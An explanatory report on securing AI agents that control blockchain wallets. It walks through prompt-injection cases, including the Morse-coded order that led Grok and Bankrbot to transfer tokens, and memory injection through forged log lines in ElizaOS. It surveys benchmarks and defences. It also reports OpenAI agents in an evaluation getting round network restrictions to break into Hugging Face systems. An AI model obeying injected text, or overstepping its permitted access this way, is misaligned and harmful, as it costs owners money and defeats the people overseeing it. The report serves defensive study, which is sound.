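# Protecting AI agents that transact on blockchains from malicious and incorrect inputs

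## How an AI agent makes a blockchain transaction, and why errors are hard to reverse

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. Some agents also control a cryptocurrency wallet, an account on a blockchain from which they can spend without a person approving each payment. A blockchain is a shared record of accounts and payments, copied across many independent computers that follow common rules for adding entries. No bank or company has to run it, and none is responsible for correcting it. If an agent acts on a false message, a wrong price or an incomplete memory, its owner can lose money within seconds and usually cannot get it back.

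*AI agents*, an introduction on the Ethereum blockchain's website, describes agents that trade, manage portfolios, tip people on social media, hire humans or other agents, and pay for data and computing power. Although the guide promotes Ethereum, it warns that agents are "very experimental".

### From a request to a block

A user might type "swap 1 ETH for dollars", where ETH is Ethereum's own currency. The blockchain holds no actual dollars, so the model has to interpret "dollars" as a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a dollar. USDC, issued by Circle, is a common choice. The model also has to decide where to trade, how poor a price to accept and how long to wait, none of which the user has specified. The exchange will probably be a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can hold and move assets by its own rules. A typical exchange contract holds a pool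 of ETH and a pool of USDC and computes its price from their sizes.

The model cannot reach the blockchain itself. It produces text, some of which is a tool call, meaning the name of a function and its arguments (here "swap", "ETH", "USDC" and "1"). Ordinary software around the model reads the call and runs the function. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions several toolkits that supply such functions, including AgentKit from the exchange company Coinbase. The software turns the call into a transaction, which specifies the exchange contract's address, the amount of ETH to send, the contract function to run, a sequence number and the highest fee the wallet will pay. A tool that mixes up units at this point can misstate a sum by a factor of a trillion, because Ethereum counts ETH in billionths of a billionth and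 USDC in millionths.

The software then signs the whole transaction with the wallet's private key, a long secret number from which the wallet's address is derived. Any computer on the network can check the signature without learning the key. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key signed exactly this transaction, but not why, so a transaction that the model composed after reading a swindler's post also passes the check. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes the private key as a "bearer asset" because whoever can sign controls the money. Credentials for ordinary web services grant narrower access, and their owners can revoke them.

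The swap in this example takes one transaction, because ETH travels with the transaction itself. Swapping USDC for ETH usually takes an extra step to approve an allowance, which lets another address take tokens from the wallet up to a stated amount. The exchange needs this permission to collect the USDC because a separate smart contract keeps the USDC balances. Applications often ask for an unlimited allowance to save the user later transactions and fees. The allowance stays in force after the swap until the owner revokes it, so a wallet can lose tokens months after the approval was signed.

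The signed transaction then enters a queue of pending transactions. The computers that assemble new blocks, called validators on Ethereum, favour transactions that offer higher fees. The sender pays for the computation even if the swap fails. Anyone can read Ethereum's public queue, and Algithami notes that traders profit by placing their own transactions just before or after someone else's, which can leave the user with a worse price than the one the model was given. While the swap is waiting, the owner can try to replace it with another transaction that has the same sequence number and a higher fee. The owner can no longer do this once a validator has put the swap into a block and the rest of the network has accepted the block. The wallet then holds USDC in place of the ETH, and within minutes the network treats the block as final.

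Agents that buy data or computing power one call at a time often pay through the x402 protocol instead, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The agent requests a resource, and the seller's server responds with a "payment required" code and its terms. The agent then signs an authorisation for a stablecoin transfer, and an intermediary called the facilitator submits it to the blockchain and pays the fee. The agent can therefore spend money by signing, without sending a transaction itself.

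### How much agents pay

Because facilitators cover the fees, an x402 payment costs the payer almost nothing beyond the sum itself, which makes the number of payments a poor measure of use. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base by the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 1,500 in mid-2025. Over 87 percent were for less than ten cents.

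Ling and colleagues, who work at universities and do not sell agents or payment services, found 136.7 million payments on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million. In 21 percent of them, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated inside a closed group of wallets. Another 64 percent stayed within a group of linked wallets. Those payments are not necessarily fraudulent, since a company that holds wallets for many customers can produce the same pattern, but they cannot be counted as independent demand. By value, at most $20.3 million was not provably manufactured, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name, so the value of independent demand lies somewhere between those figures. They estimate that fees for all the payments came to about $355,583, roughly a quarter of a cent each, so inflating the total is cheap. The Chainalysis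 total is so close to their raw count that it presumably includes the circular payments too.

Hodge (2026), writing for TRM Labs, a second company in the same business, reached a similar view in September 2026. *Who's Actually Paying?* identified 198.9 million x402 payments across three blockchains, worth about $52.7 million in total, and judged that most of the volume did not come from agents.

Registration counts also overstate the number of working agents. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where agents can list an identity and collect ratings. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service address, or around 12,000 agents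 in total.

Independent use in late 2026 looks small and experimental, but none of these figures covers agents that trade, where one transaction can move far more than ten cents. The figures therefore don't show how much a single wallet can lose. Owners also have little time to spot a mistake. Grigera Naón reports that the median delay between a wallet's first deposit and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, although the manufactured payments may have affected this number too.

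### What the model is given

Between the user's words and the tool call stands the model's decision, and that decision depends on the context: everything the model is given when it decides. It is convenient to write the context as

c = (p, d, k, h)

where p is the request, d is data from outside, k is stored knowledge and h is history. Different people can write to each part.

| Part | In the swap | Who can write to it |
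|---|---|---|
| p, request | "Swap 1 ETH for dollars" | The user; on social media, anyone who can message the agent |
| d, outside data | The ETH price, the wallet's balance, web pages, token names | Price services, website owners, token creators, other agents |
| k, stored knowledge | The address of the USDC contract, instructions for using the exchange | Developers, authors of reference documents and skill files, sometimes the agent |
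| h, history | Earlier messages, past trades, saved notes | The agent, and indirectly everyone whose words it has recorded |

The wallet's owner controls only some of this input. The model receives all four parts as one piece of text. Labels mark where the request ends and the data begins, but nothing forces the model to follow them, so someone who can write to just one part may be able to change the transaction. Material can also move between parts. For example, a web page enters as d, but if the agent saves a note about it, the note comes back later as h, and its source may no longer be visible.

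Algithami points out that language models sample their output, so the same input can give different answers on different runs. An agent that handled the swap correctly in one test may still build a wrong transaction from identical inputs. A blockchain, by contrast, executes whatever transaction it receives the same way every time.

### Why a loss is hard to undo

Marino and Juels attribute the difficulty of reversing errors to the design of blockchains. They use "sovereignty" to mean that no institution can halt a transfer or freeze an account. Banks can do both with ordinary money, and governments can order them to, but the designers of public blockchains deliberately left out any such institution. Immutability means that nobody can change or erase an entry once the network has agreed on it. A bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong recipient, but on a blockchain the money comes back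 only if the recipient signs a second payment returning it. Pseudonymity makes that recipient hard to find, because addresses derive from keys and carry no names, so the user may see which address received the ETH without knowing whose it is.

Marino and Juels acknowledge exceptions to all of this. The most useful one for agents concerns stablecoins, whose issuers can write controls into the token's contract that let them block an address and freeze its balance. If an agent completes the swap and then sends the USDC to a thief, Circle can freeze it, whereas ETH has no issuer that could do so. In principle, this exception applies to most small purchases made through x402, since USDC made up 99.6 percent of x402 payments by value, according to *Stablecoins Court CFOs as Crypto Loses Washington*, a PYMNTS trade report of September 2026. But an issuer is unlikely to open a case over a ten-cent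 payment, a freeze only works if it comes before the thief exchanges the tokens, and freezing them does not by itself return them.

Exchanges can also stop some thieves from cashing out. A thief who wants money in a bank account normally has to sell the cryptocurrency somewhere, and an exchange that verifies its customers' identities can block the withdrawal. Companies that hold wallets for customers can do the same. But Marino and Juels add that thieves can choose exchanges with lax checks, or send the funds through mixers, which are services that obscure the link between sender and recipient.

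The operator of an agent may also reimburse the user. This shifts the loss to the operator without reversing the transaction, and the blockchain has no mechanism to make the operator pay. Finally, a network's participants can agree to change its record, as Ethereum's did in 2016 after a theft from The DAO, an investment fund. Most of the network had to adopt new software to make that change, and the owner of one mistaken agent cannot expect such help.

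### A malicious instruction, a false fact, an honest error

An attacker can cause a bad transaction by placing an instruction where the agent will read and follow it. This is called prompt injection when the instruction is hidden in material the agent was supposed to treat only as data. Marino and Juels cite AIXBT, an agent with its own wallet, which sent about $100,000 worth of ETH to an attacker after what they describe as a command injection.

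False data can lead an agent to make a harmful transaction without giving it any instructions. Suppose a price service reports ETH at a tenth of its market price. The agent then accepts a ruinous swap while following the user's request exactly. A filter that searches for hidden commands doesn't catch the error, because the false price contains no command and looks just like a true one. An attacker or a fault in the service may have caused the false report.

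An AI agent can make an error without an attacker or false input, as happened with Lobstar Wilde, an agent running on a program called OpenClaw. Its creator had given it a wallet with $50,000 and an account on the social network X. Strangers then launched a token in its name and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply. The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money. On 22 February 2026, a user asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, worth about $300, and the agent sent its entire holding of the token, about 52 million.

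Reports disagree on the dollar value of the transfer. Marino and Juels give $450,000, as does the creator. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in an incident database, gives $441,000, and Rabbit's *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* gives about $250,000. Rabbit and the creator agree that 5 percent of the token supply was transferred, so the figures probably differ because they use different token prices. Each figure multiplies the number of tokens by the price at some moment, and nobody could count on selling so large a share of a new token at that price. Marino and Juels also write that the accident raised the price of SOL by 32 percent. The rise was more likely in the price of the Lobstar token, since the agent sent Lobstar tokens and the creator describes their market value recovering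 within an hour.

The cause is in dispute as well. The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, gives the cause as a misreading of the request. The creator, writing as pashpashpash, gives a more detailed explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The name of one tool call exceeded a 200-character limit, and the model's provider rejected every further request in that session. OpenClaw normally has the agent save important facts to files before it shortens a long conversation, but the session crashed before the agent could do so. The creator opened a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it recovered its habit of giving, but not the information that it already owned 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, and mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought.

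Although this explanation comes from the builder, it accounts for the size of the transfer, which a misread request does not. The balance in d was correct, but one fact was missing from h, another part of the context. The beggar may well have invented the story, but it did not set the amount, and a filter for malicious text would have found nothing to catch. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have exposed the mistake, and a cap on transfer size could have stopped it. The transfer was not reversed. Publicity then drove trading in the token, which earned the agent fees, and the wallet held over $300,000 by that evening, but few owners can count on such luck.

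## Instructions hidden in posts, web pages and messages from other agents

Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens without an attacker's help. An attacker can try to cause the same result by leaving an instruction where an agent will read it. Nobody has found a reliable way to make a language model ignore such text, because the model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

The markers around each part of the context do not create such a boundary. They are tokens (words or fragments of words) like the rest of the text, and the model has learned what they mean only from examples. A stranger's sentence can therefore affect which tool the model chooses, just as the owner's can.

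Older kinds of software have a boundary between instructions and data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and three American universities, among others, gives two examples. A processor can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, which makes it much harder to run incoming data as a program. A database can accept a prepared statement, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and the customer's text only fills in a blank. Language models have no equivalent. Forbidding a model to follow any instructions it finds in data would also make it much less useful, since an agent could no longer learn to use a new exchange from the exchange's documentation.

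### Where an agent meets strangers' text

Any user on X can write to an agent that has an account there, and the agent may receive the message as a request. Web pages and documentation enter the agent's context when it looks something up. An agent that pays bills reads invoices, and under x402 the seller's server writes the payment terms that the agent reads before it signs.

Blockchains add some entry points for hidden instructions. Whoever creates a token chooses its name, and a tool that lists the wallet's contents passes that name to the model. Anyone can usually send a token to an address without asking the owner, so an attacker can deliver text to an agent that never opens a web page. Many blockchain projects let their token holders vote on changes, and an agent that votes for its owner has to read proposals that other people wrote. Agents that trade with other agents read those agents'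 replies and the descriptions in public registries such as ERC-8004.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on agents, most of which had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. In one, which the security researcher J. Rehberger described in 2025, a web page led an agent that operates a computer to click a button that secretly copied a command, then to paste the command into a terminal and run it. In another, a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work, caused the programming agent Cursor to leak credentials from a developer's computer. Small changes of wording got past Cursor's safeguards, but the attack worked only if the developer had switched off confirmation prompts. Experiments with the agent framework ElizaOS have shown that an agent can also save hostile text and act on it in a later session.

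### The Grok and Bankrbot loss

On 4 May 2026, an attacker got one AI system to write an order that a second system carried out. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to X users who tag it. Bankrbot, an agent run by the company Bankr, trades or sends tokens in response to plain-language orders, including those posted on X. Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet assigned to Grok to a stranger's address. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs how this happened.

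The first weak point was how Bankr assigns wallet ownership. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. This is reasonable for a person, whose account has a password. But Grok replies to anyone who asks, so any X user could influence what the wallet's apparent owner wrote.

The wallet also held a Bankr Club Membership, an NFT (a unique, non-interchangeable token) that expanded what Bankrbot would do for it. According to CryptoSlate, the attacker identified this NFT in the wallet beforehand, but BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* report that the attacker sent it there. If they are right, an outsider raised the wallet's privileges by sending it a token.

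The attacker then posted a message in Morse code, but later deleted it, so its exact form is known only second-hand. Grok correctly translated the message into a plain English order to transfer the tokens and posted the order, tagging Bankrbot. The order was properly worded and came from the account that owned the wallet, so Bankrbot signed and broadcast the transfer, as it was designed to do. The attacker did not need a private key or a flaw in a smart contract.

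BeInCrypto and Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security Report* (2026) value the tokens at about $174,000, within CryptoSlate's range of $155,000 to $200,000. The recipient quickly sold them. Bankr's developer, who writes as 0xDeployer, said that 80 percent of the funds had come back. AMBCrypto gives 80 to 88 percent, paid in ETH and USDC, and adds that official statements had not fully confirmed the details. Some reports treated the remainder as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the whole affair theft. It says the attacker offered to return the 80 percent only after its members had obtained his personal details. If so, the recovery depended on identifying the thief, which is usually difficult because blockchain addresses are pseudonymous.

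An earlier version of Bankrbot would have ignored Grok's reply. 0xDeployer said it had a fixed rule to disregard Grok, meant to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another, but the developers did not carry the rule over when they rewrote the agent. The rule probably dated from March 2025, when, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), Grok issued 17 tokens through Bankrbot and the developers cut off its access. So Bankr had known about the danger for more than a year, and a test that sent the new version an order from Grok's account would have shown that the rule was missing.

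Bankr has since restored a stricter block on Grok and offers account owners several optional controls. They can restrict which internet addresses may use their API keys (the credentials other software uses to access Bankr), limit what each key may do, or turn off orders from X replies. Only the last of these would have stopped an order that came through X, but somebody would have had to turn it on, and BeInCrypto reports that the wallet had no administrator at xAI.

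### The breach of 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 May Bankr announced, without giving a cause, that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It halted swaps, transfers and token launches and promised to reimburse every loss.

Most outlets repeated an explanation from Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, who pointed to the same connection between Grok and Bankrbot. But in his post, which The Merkle (2026) reproduces, he attributes the explanation to a reply from Bankrbot's own account, which described a "social engineering exploit targeting the trust layer between automated agents". Bankrbot was answering users itself at the time, since BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) describes the agent telling a victim that his balances were at zero. The explanation may therefore be a language model's output based on what people had already written about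 4 May, not the finding of an investigation.

Other details fit this explanation poorly. On 4 May the attacker could spend only from Grok's wallet, because Bankr tied the order to the account that posted it. To reach 14 wallets belonging to other accounts, the attacker would have needed some further fault. The entrepreneur Austen Allred, one of the victims, found no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account, which led Bitcoinist (2026) to suggest that the attacker had obtained private keys in some other way. Bankr advised victims to create new wallets on clean devices and scan their computers for malware. This may have been a precaution, but these steps would not stop an attack that worked only through public posts. The cause is unconfirmed, so the breach should not count as a second proven case of prompt injection.

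The sum is equally uncertain. The Merkle reports at least $170,000, which is so close to the loss of 4 May that the two incidents may have been confused. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* (2026) gives $150,000 for all 14 wallets, whereas Bitcoinist reports that some users lost that much from a single wallet. Yu Xian found $440,000 in three addresses linked to the attacker, but those addresses may also have held money from elsewhere. The security company Blockaid, quoted in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026), refers to a $216,000 exploit at Bankr but doesn't make clear which incident it means. It calls the exploit the first of its kind, although the AIXBT loss that Marino and Juels describe came earlier. Blockaid also predicts further incidents, but it has a commercial interest in that prediction because it supplies Bankr with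 transaction checks.

### Marking, detecting and ranking outside text

The simplest defence against prompt injection is to mark outside text as data. A developer puts the text between special markers and trains the model to ignore any instruction found there, as in StruQ (Chen, Piet et al., 2025). The software also has to remove copies of the markers from the outside text, or an attacker could end the data section early. Marking adds little computation, but an agent that ignores every instruction in outside text is less useful because it can no longer follow a legitimate manual.

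A detector model reads outside text before the agent does and blocks whatever looks like an injected instruction. This leaves the agent's own model unchanged, but every false alarm blocks information the agent needs, and ordinary documentation is full of instructions that could trigger one. Encoded instructions are even harder to detect. A detector that looked only for plain English commands would have passed the Morse code to Grok, and Bankrbot would have needed its own check on the translation. Encoded instructions still worked against Grok in August 2026, when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that the chatbot was still leaking personal information two months after researchers had informed xAI.

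Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. In the instruction hierarchy of Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), the developer's instructions outrank the user's, which outrank anything a tool returns. The model learns to follow the higher-ranking source from training examples in which the sources conflict. A later method, instructional segment embedding, gives the model a signal of each token's source, so it doesn't have to rely on markers alone. Ranking preserves more of the model's usefulness than a complete ban, since the model can still follow a manual that doesn't conflict with the request. But it would probably not have prevented the loss of 4 May, because Grok's user asked only for a translation, which broke no rule, and Bankrbot received the order from the owner's account, its highest-ranking source.

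Developers often test these defences against a fixed collection of known attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and revise the text until it works, and a test that allows this is called adaptive. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* and found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection. Pandya and colleagues (2025) broke defences based on extra training by exploiting knowledge of the model's internal structure, which an attacker has only if the model's files are public or stolen. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that attackers have also succeeded without that knowledge. Choudhary and colleagues (2025) evaded detectors that search data for embedded instructions. Putting a detector in front of a trained model doesn't simply multiply the protection, because an attacker can optimise one text against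 each defence and combine the results.

From this record *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model. It offers no proof, and a defence that lowers the attack success rate still has value. How much it has for a wallet depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

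1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Posting 300 times on X costs almost nothing, and one success can empty a wallet that has no spending limit. Real attempts are not independent, because the same model may resist every version of a weak attack. But an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than this calculation suggests.

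### Designs in which untrusted text cannot choose actions

CaMeL, presented by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is designed to limit what injected text can do, on the assumption that some will get through. Suppose the owner asks an agent to pay this month's hosting invoice. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the amount and address, and sends the payment. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the two values when the program runs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the owner's rules before making the payment. A hidden order in the invoice to empty the wallet has no effect because the program has no step for it.

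The invoice can still supply a thief's address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general point that hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. The protection therefore depends on the interpreter having good rules about addresses. For example, a rule could require the owner's approval for any payment to an address taken from an invoice, unless the address is already on an allowlist.

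This design makes the agent less flexible. An agent that must write its program before it reads anything cannot easily handle a task whose steps depend on what it finds, such as following the documentation of an unfamiliar exchange. The owner can approve exceptions, but frequent requests make people less attentive, and their approval gives no protection once they click through without checking. Kolluri and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of requests by having the agent consider where its data came from when it plans, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that their method preserved the agent's usefulness.

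CaMeL would also not have protected Bankrbot by itself, because its guarantees assume a trusted request, and Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as that request. The planning model would have written a program that correctly carried out the theft. Bankr first had to decide whose messages to treat as instructions, as the discarded rule had done for one account.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* first appeared in May 2026, and its revised version extends this approach to agents in general. It compares the model to a program running under an operating system. The operating system checks every request to open a file or use the network and refuses those that the rules forbid, so security does not depend on the program behaving well. Similarly, a component called a reference monitor should sit between the model and its tools and check each action against an explicit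 policy. The model can propose any action, but outside content can never widen what the policy permits. The same check applies to actions that result from injected instructions and to those that result from the model's own errors, such as Lobstar Wilde's.

The monitor has to check every path to a protected resource, because an attacker may need only one unchecked path. The programming agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable. In 2025 Rehberger showed that an instruction hidden in a code file could use ping to send out secret keys by placing them in the computer name, which is passed to a server when ping looks it up. A wallet policy that checks transfers but not allowances would have a similar gap.

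Information flow control, another proposal, attaches a label to each piece of data and uses the label to restrict where the data may go. This is difficult with language models because when a model reads the owner's request, a price and a stranger's post together, nobody can tell which of them shaped the output, so the output has to carry all three labels. After a few steps almost everything carries every label, and a rule against payments influenced by strangers blocks almost all payments. CaMeL avoids part of this problem by keeping outside text away from the model that plans. A signature on a document can show who wrote it and may justify a less restrictive label, but a signed document can still be wrong or malicious.

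Writing the policy is also difficult, because owners state their wishes in ordinary language, and an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" has no exact translation into rules that software can enforce. Existing tools often have a language model do the translation and do not verify the result, so the policy again depends on an untrusted component. Policies are easier to write for a wallet than for a general assistant, because a simple transfer has a recipient, a token and an amount, which software can check against fixed limits. They are harder to write when the agent may call any smart contract, because the effect of a call depends on the contract's code.

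The evidence for this position is retrospective. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds that all eleven attacks violated the principle of secure information flow and argues that its principles, if implemented, could have prevented them, but it does not build such a system and test it against those attacks. An incident in July 2026 also raised doubts about whether outside controls can contain a capable model at all. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI agents with some of the model's safeguards disabled used a shared service for downloading software to get around network restrictions and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. No outside attacker directed them. The paper attributes the failure to incomplete controls, since the shared service could make internet requests that the agents were not allowed to make directly. This diagnosis is plausible, but a defender of outside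 controls can explain almost any failure that way afterwards, and it does little to help an owner judge in advance whether a policy is complete.

Supporters of better models can point out that outside controls take engineering work and make an agent slower and less useful, while training and classifiers have substantially reduced successful attacks. They can add that a transaction may satisfy every rule and still be wrong. If a policy allows swaps of up to $500 on a certain exchange, a post containing hidden instructions can still cause a foolish swap of $499. Only a component that understands the owner's purpose could object, and at present that means a model, either the agent's own or a second one that reviews its transactions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robust models reduce the burden on other defences, but it rejects a model's judgement as the sole authorisation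 for an action. For a wallet, the disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to improve the model or the outside controls first. A fixed limit bounds the loss even from an attack that no one has seen before, and a better model reduces the number of attacks that the limit has to contain.

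## False entries in an agent's memory

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so ordinary software has to store what an agent needs to remember, such as a past trade or a user's preferences. The software writes a record to a database when a session ends. When a new request arrives, it searches the database for related entries and places them in the context beside the request, as the history h.

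Some memory programs save whole conversations, some split them into short passages, and others use a language model to extract individual facts. Many search by converting the request and each entry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returning the entries whose numbers are closest to the request's. They therefore tend to return an entry about sending ETH when somebody asks the agent to send ETH, whether or not the entry is true.

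Memory injection means planting false entries in an agent's memory. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker gains write access to the memory database, from an indirect form, in which the attacker supplies text that the agent itself saves. The paper's experiments focus on the indirect form, which doesn't require breaking into the database.

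A false entry can pass for the agent's own history because its source is often lost. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade and use social media, shows the model past conversations as a running log without verifying who wrote each line. A stranger can send one message containing several lines in the log's format, including replies the agent never gave. Once saved, these lines look the same as genuine ones.

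Summarising can have the same effect even if the attacker forges nothing. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that contains an instruction for an agent to resume a certain workflow in future. The model that summarises the session may record the workflow as the user's own, without mentioning the web page.

### How text on Discord redirected a payment on X

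Patlan and colleagues connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and a wallet. They began with an ordinary prompt injection, a reply on X asking the agent for 0.001 ETH. The agent paid, first on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no market value, and then on Ethereum itself. Marking outside text as data and warning the model about it stopped this attack.

On 4 March 2025, researchers redirected a payment by planting false entries in the memory of an ElizaOS agent. They sent the agent a message on the chat service Discord that contained fake log entries with an instruction to send every transfer to one particular address. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question, but ElizaOS saved the whole message. An account on X then asked the same agent to send 0.001 ETH on Sepolia to a different address, and the agent sent it to the address from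 Discord. ElizaOS uses one memory for all the platforms an agent is connected to, so text from one platform can affect requests on another.

ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the model, inside the modules that sign transactions. The attack still worked because it only required the model to request a transfer to the wrong address. The agent's public reply included the substituted address, but less than half a minute later the agent confirmed that the transfer had gone through.

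### What CrAIBench measured

To find out how often such attacks succeed, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated tasks that extends AgentDojo, an earlier test for prompt injection. The version in their Financial Cryptography 2026 paper has 166 tasks and 685 injections in three domains:

- Basic blockchain operations such as transfers have 32 tasks and 64 injections, most of them blunt.
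- Trading has 94 tasks and 470 injections, worded to look plausible in many different tasks.
- DAOs and NFTs have 40 tasks and 151 injections, including the most manipulative ones. A DAO is an organisation whose members vote on how to run a project or spend its money.

An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as sending money to the wrong account. Software checks this by examining the simulated accounts and files after the run, without using another model to judge the result. The benchmark also records how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack.

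The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 135 multi-step tasks, which come with 564 injections. Both attacks used the same core text, but prompt injections wrapped it in a persuasive message that addressed the model by name, while memory injections introduced it with a neutral line about past actions. Memory injection still succeeded more often against every model. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompt injection worked in no more than 6 percent of cases in any domain, while memory injection worked in 55.1 percent overall.

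This comparison may exaggerate the difference. CrAIBench puts the false history directly into the context, so its figures cover only cases where the agent has already saved and retrieved the entry. In the paper's sample run, the false memory is also labelled as a user message, whereas prompt injections arrive as tool results. Models trained to rank their sources give user messages more weight than tool results, so part of the gap may come from the label. A real agent that labels its memories this way would have the same weakness, but its developer could change the label.

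### Cautious prompts, detectors and extra training

The 55.1 percent is an average over three system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. The default prompt had no specific warning about attacks. The secure prompt told the model to be wary of risky or unrelated material in its memory. The confirmation prompt told it to get the user's explicit approval before any transaction. The researchers marked retrieved text as data in all three cases. Pooling their results across the three domains gives these rates:

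| System prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: successful memory attacks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: tasks completed without an attack | GPT-4o: successful memory attacks | GPT-4o: tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 75% | 93% | 95% | 90% |
| Secure | 51% | 93% | 77% | 90% |
| Confirmation | 40% | 75% | 48% | 19% |

The secure prompt did not reduce the number of tasks these two models completed, but half of the attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet still succeeded. The confirmation prompt lowered the attack success rate further, but GPT-4o then completed only 25 of the 135 ordinary tasks, presumably because the simulation has no user who can reply. Some of the attacks this prompt seemed to prevent may have failed only because the agent was waiting for an answer.

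Patlan and colleagues also put three prompt injection detectors in front of GPT-4o with the secure prompt. PromptGuard 2 did best but missed about half of the false memories, and ProtectAI's detector missed more. The researchers had adjusted both to raise false alarms on fewer than 10 percent of harmless inputs. DataSentinel, which they could not adjust, raised false alarms on 40 percent of harmless user tasks and barely reduced the attack success rate. According to the researchers, the detectors do poorly because they look for commands, while a false memory reads like an instruction the agent accepted long ago. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of such attacks, likewise finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover them.

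Fine-tuning gave the best result. The researchers added false memories to 2,199 blockchain requests and mixed in 3,000 ordinary requests. Each example included a short chain of reasoning from GPT-4o that led to the right tool call. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, on these examples and tested it on the benchmark's 31 single-step tasks. The attack success rate fell from 85.1 to 1.7 percent, compared with 55.4 percent for the original model with a security prompt. The trained model completed the user's task in 85.1 percent of the attacked runs, up from 44.6 percent. Training without the reasoning lowered the attack success rate only to 8.3 percent.

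The 1.7 percent rate represents two successes in 121 attacks. Even if the attacks were independent, the true rate could be nearly 6 percent. The researchers also wrote both the training and test attacks, and the test attacks did not adapt to the trained model. The published results do not show whether the model still uses genuine memories. A model that had learned to ignore its history could score just as well on tasks that do not require that history.

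### Memory attacks on models from 2026

All these models are old by late 2026. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 date from 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. Memory attacks still work in newer tests, but those tests use general assistants with no blockchain wallet, so they do not provide an up-to-date CrAIBench score.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text hidden in documents that a user gives to an assistant, such as articles, legal filings and computer code, could make the assistant save a false fact about the user. It measured separately how often the assistant saved the false memory, retrieved it in a later session, and acted on it. The table gives the results for false memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools. The middle column covers tests in which the model decided what to save. The last column covers later requests on a related subject,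 and counts only cases in which the memory had reached the context.

| Model | Saved the false memory | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 80% |

Agents retrieved 94 to 98 percent of the false memories when the later request was related, compared with 13 to 18 percent when it was not. Across all three stages, 3 to 66 percent of attacks succeeded on related requests, depending on the model.

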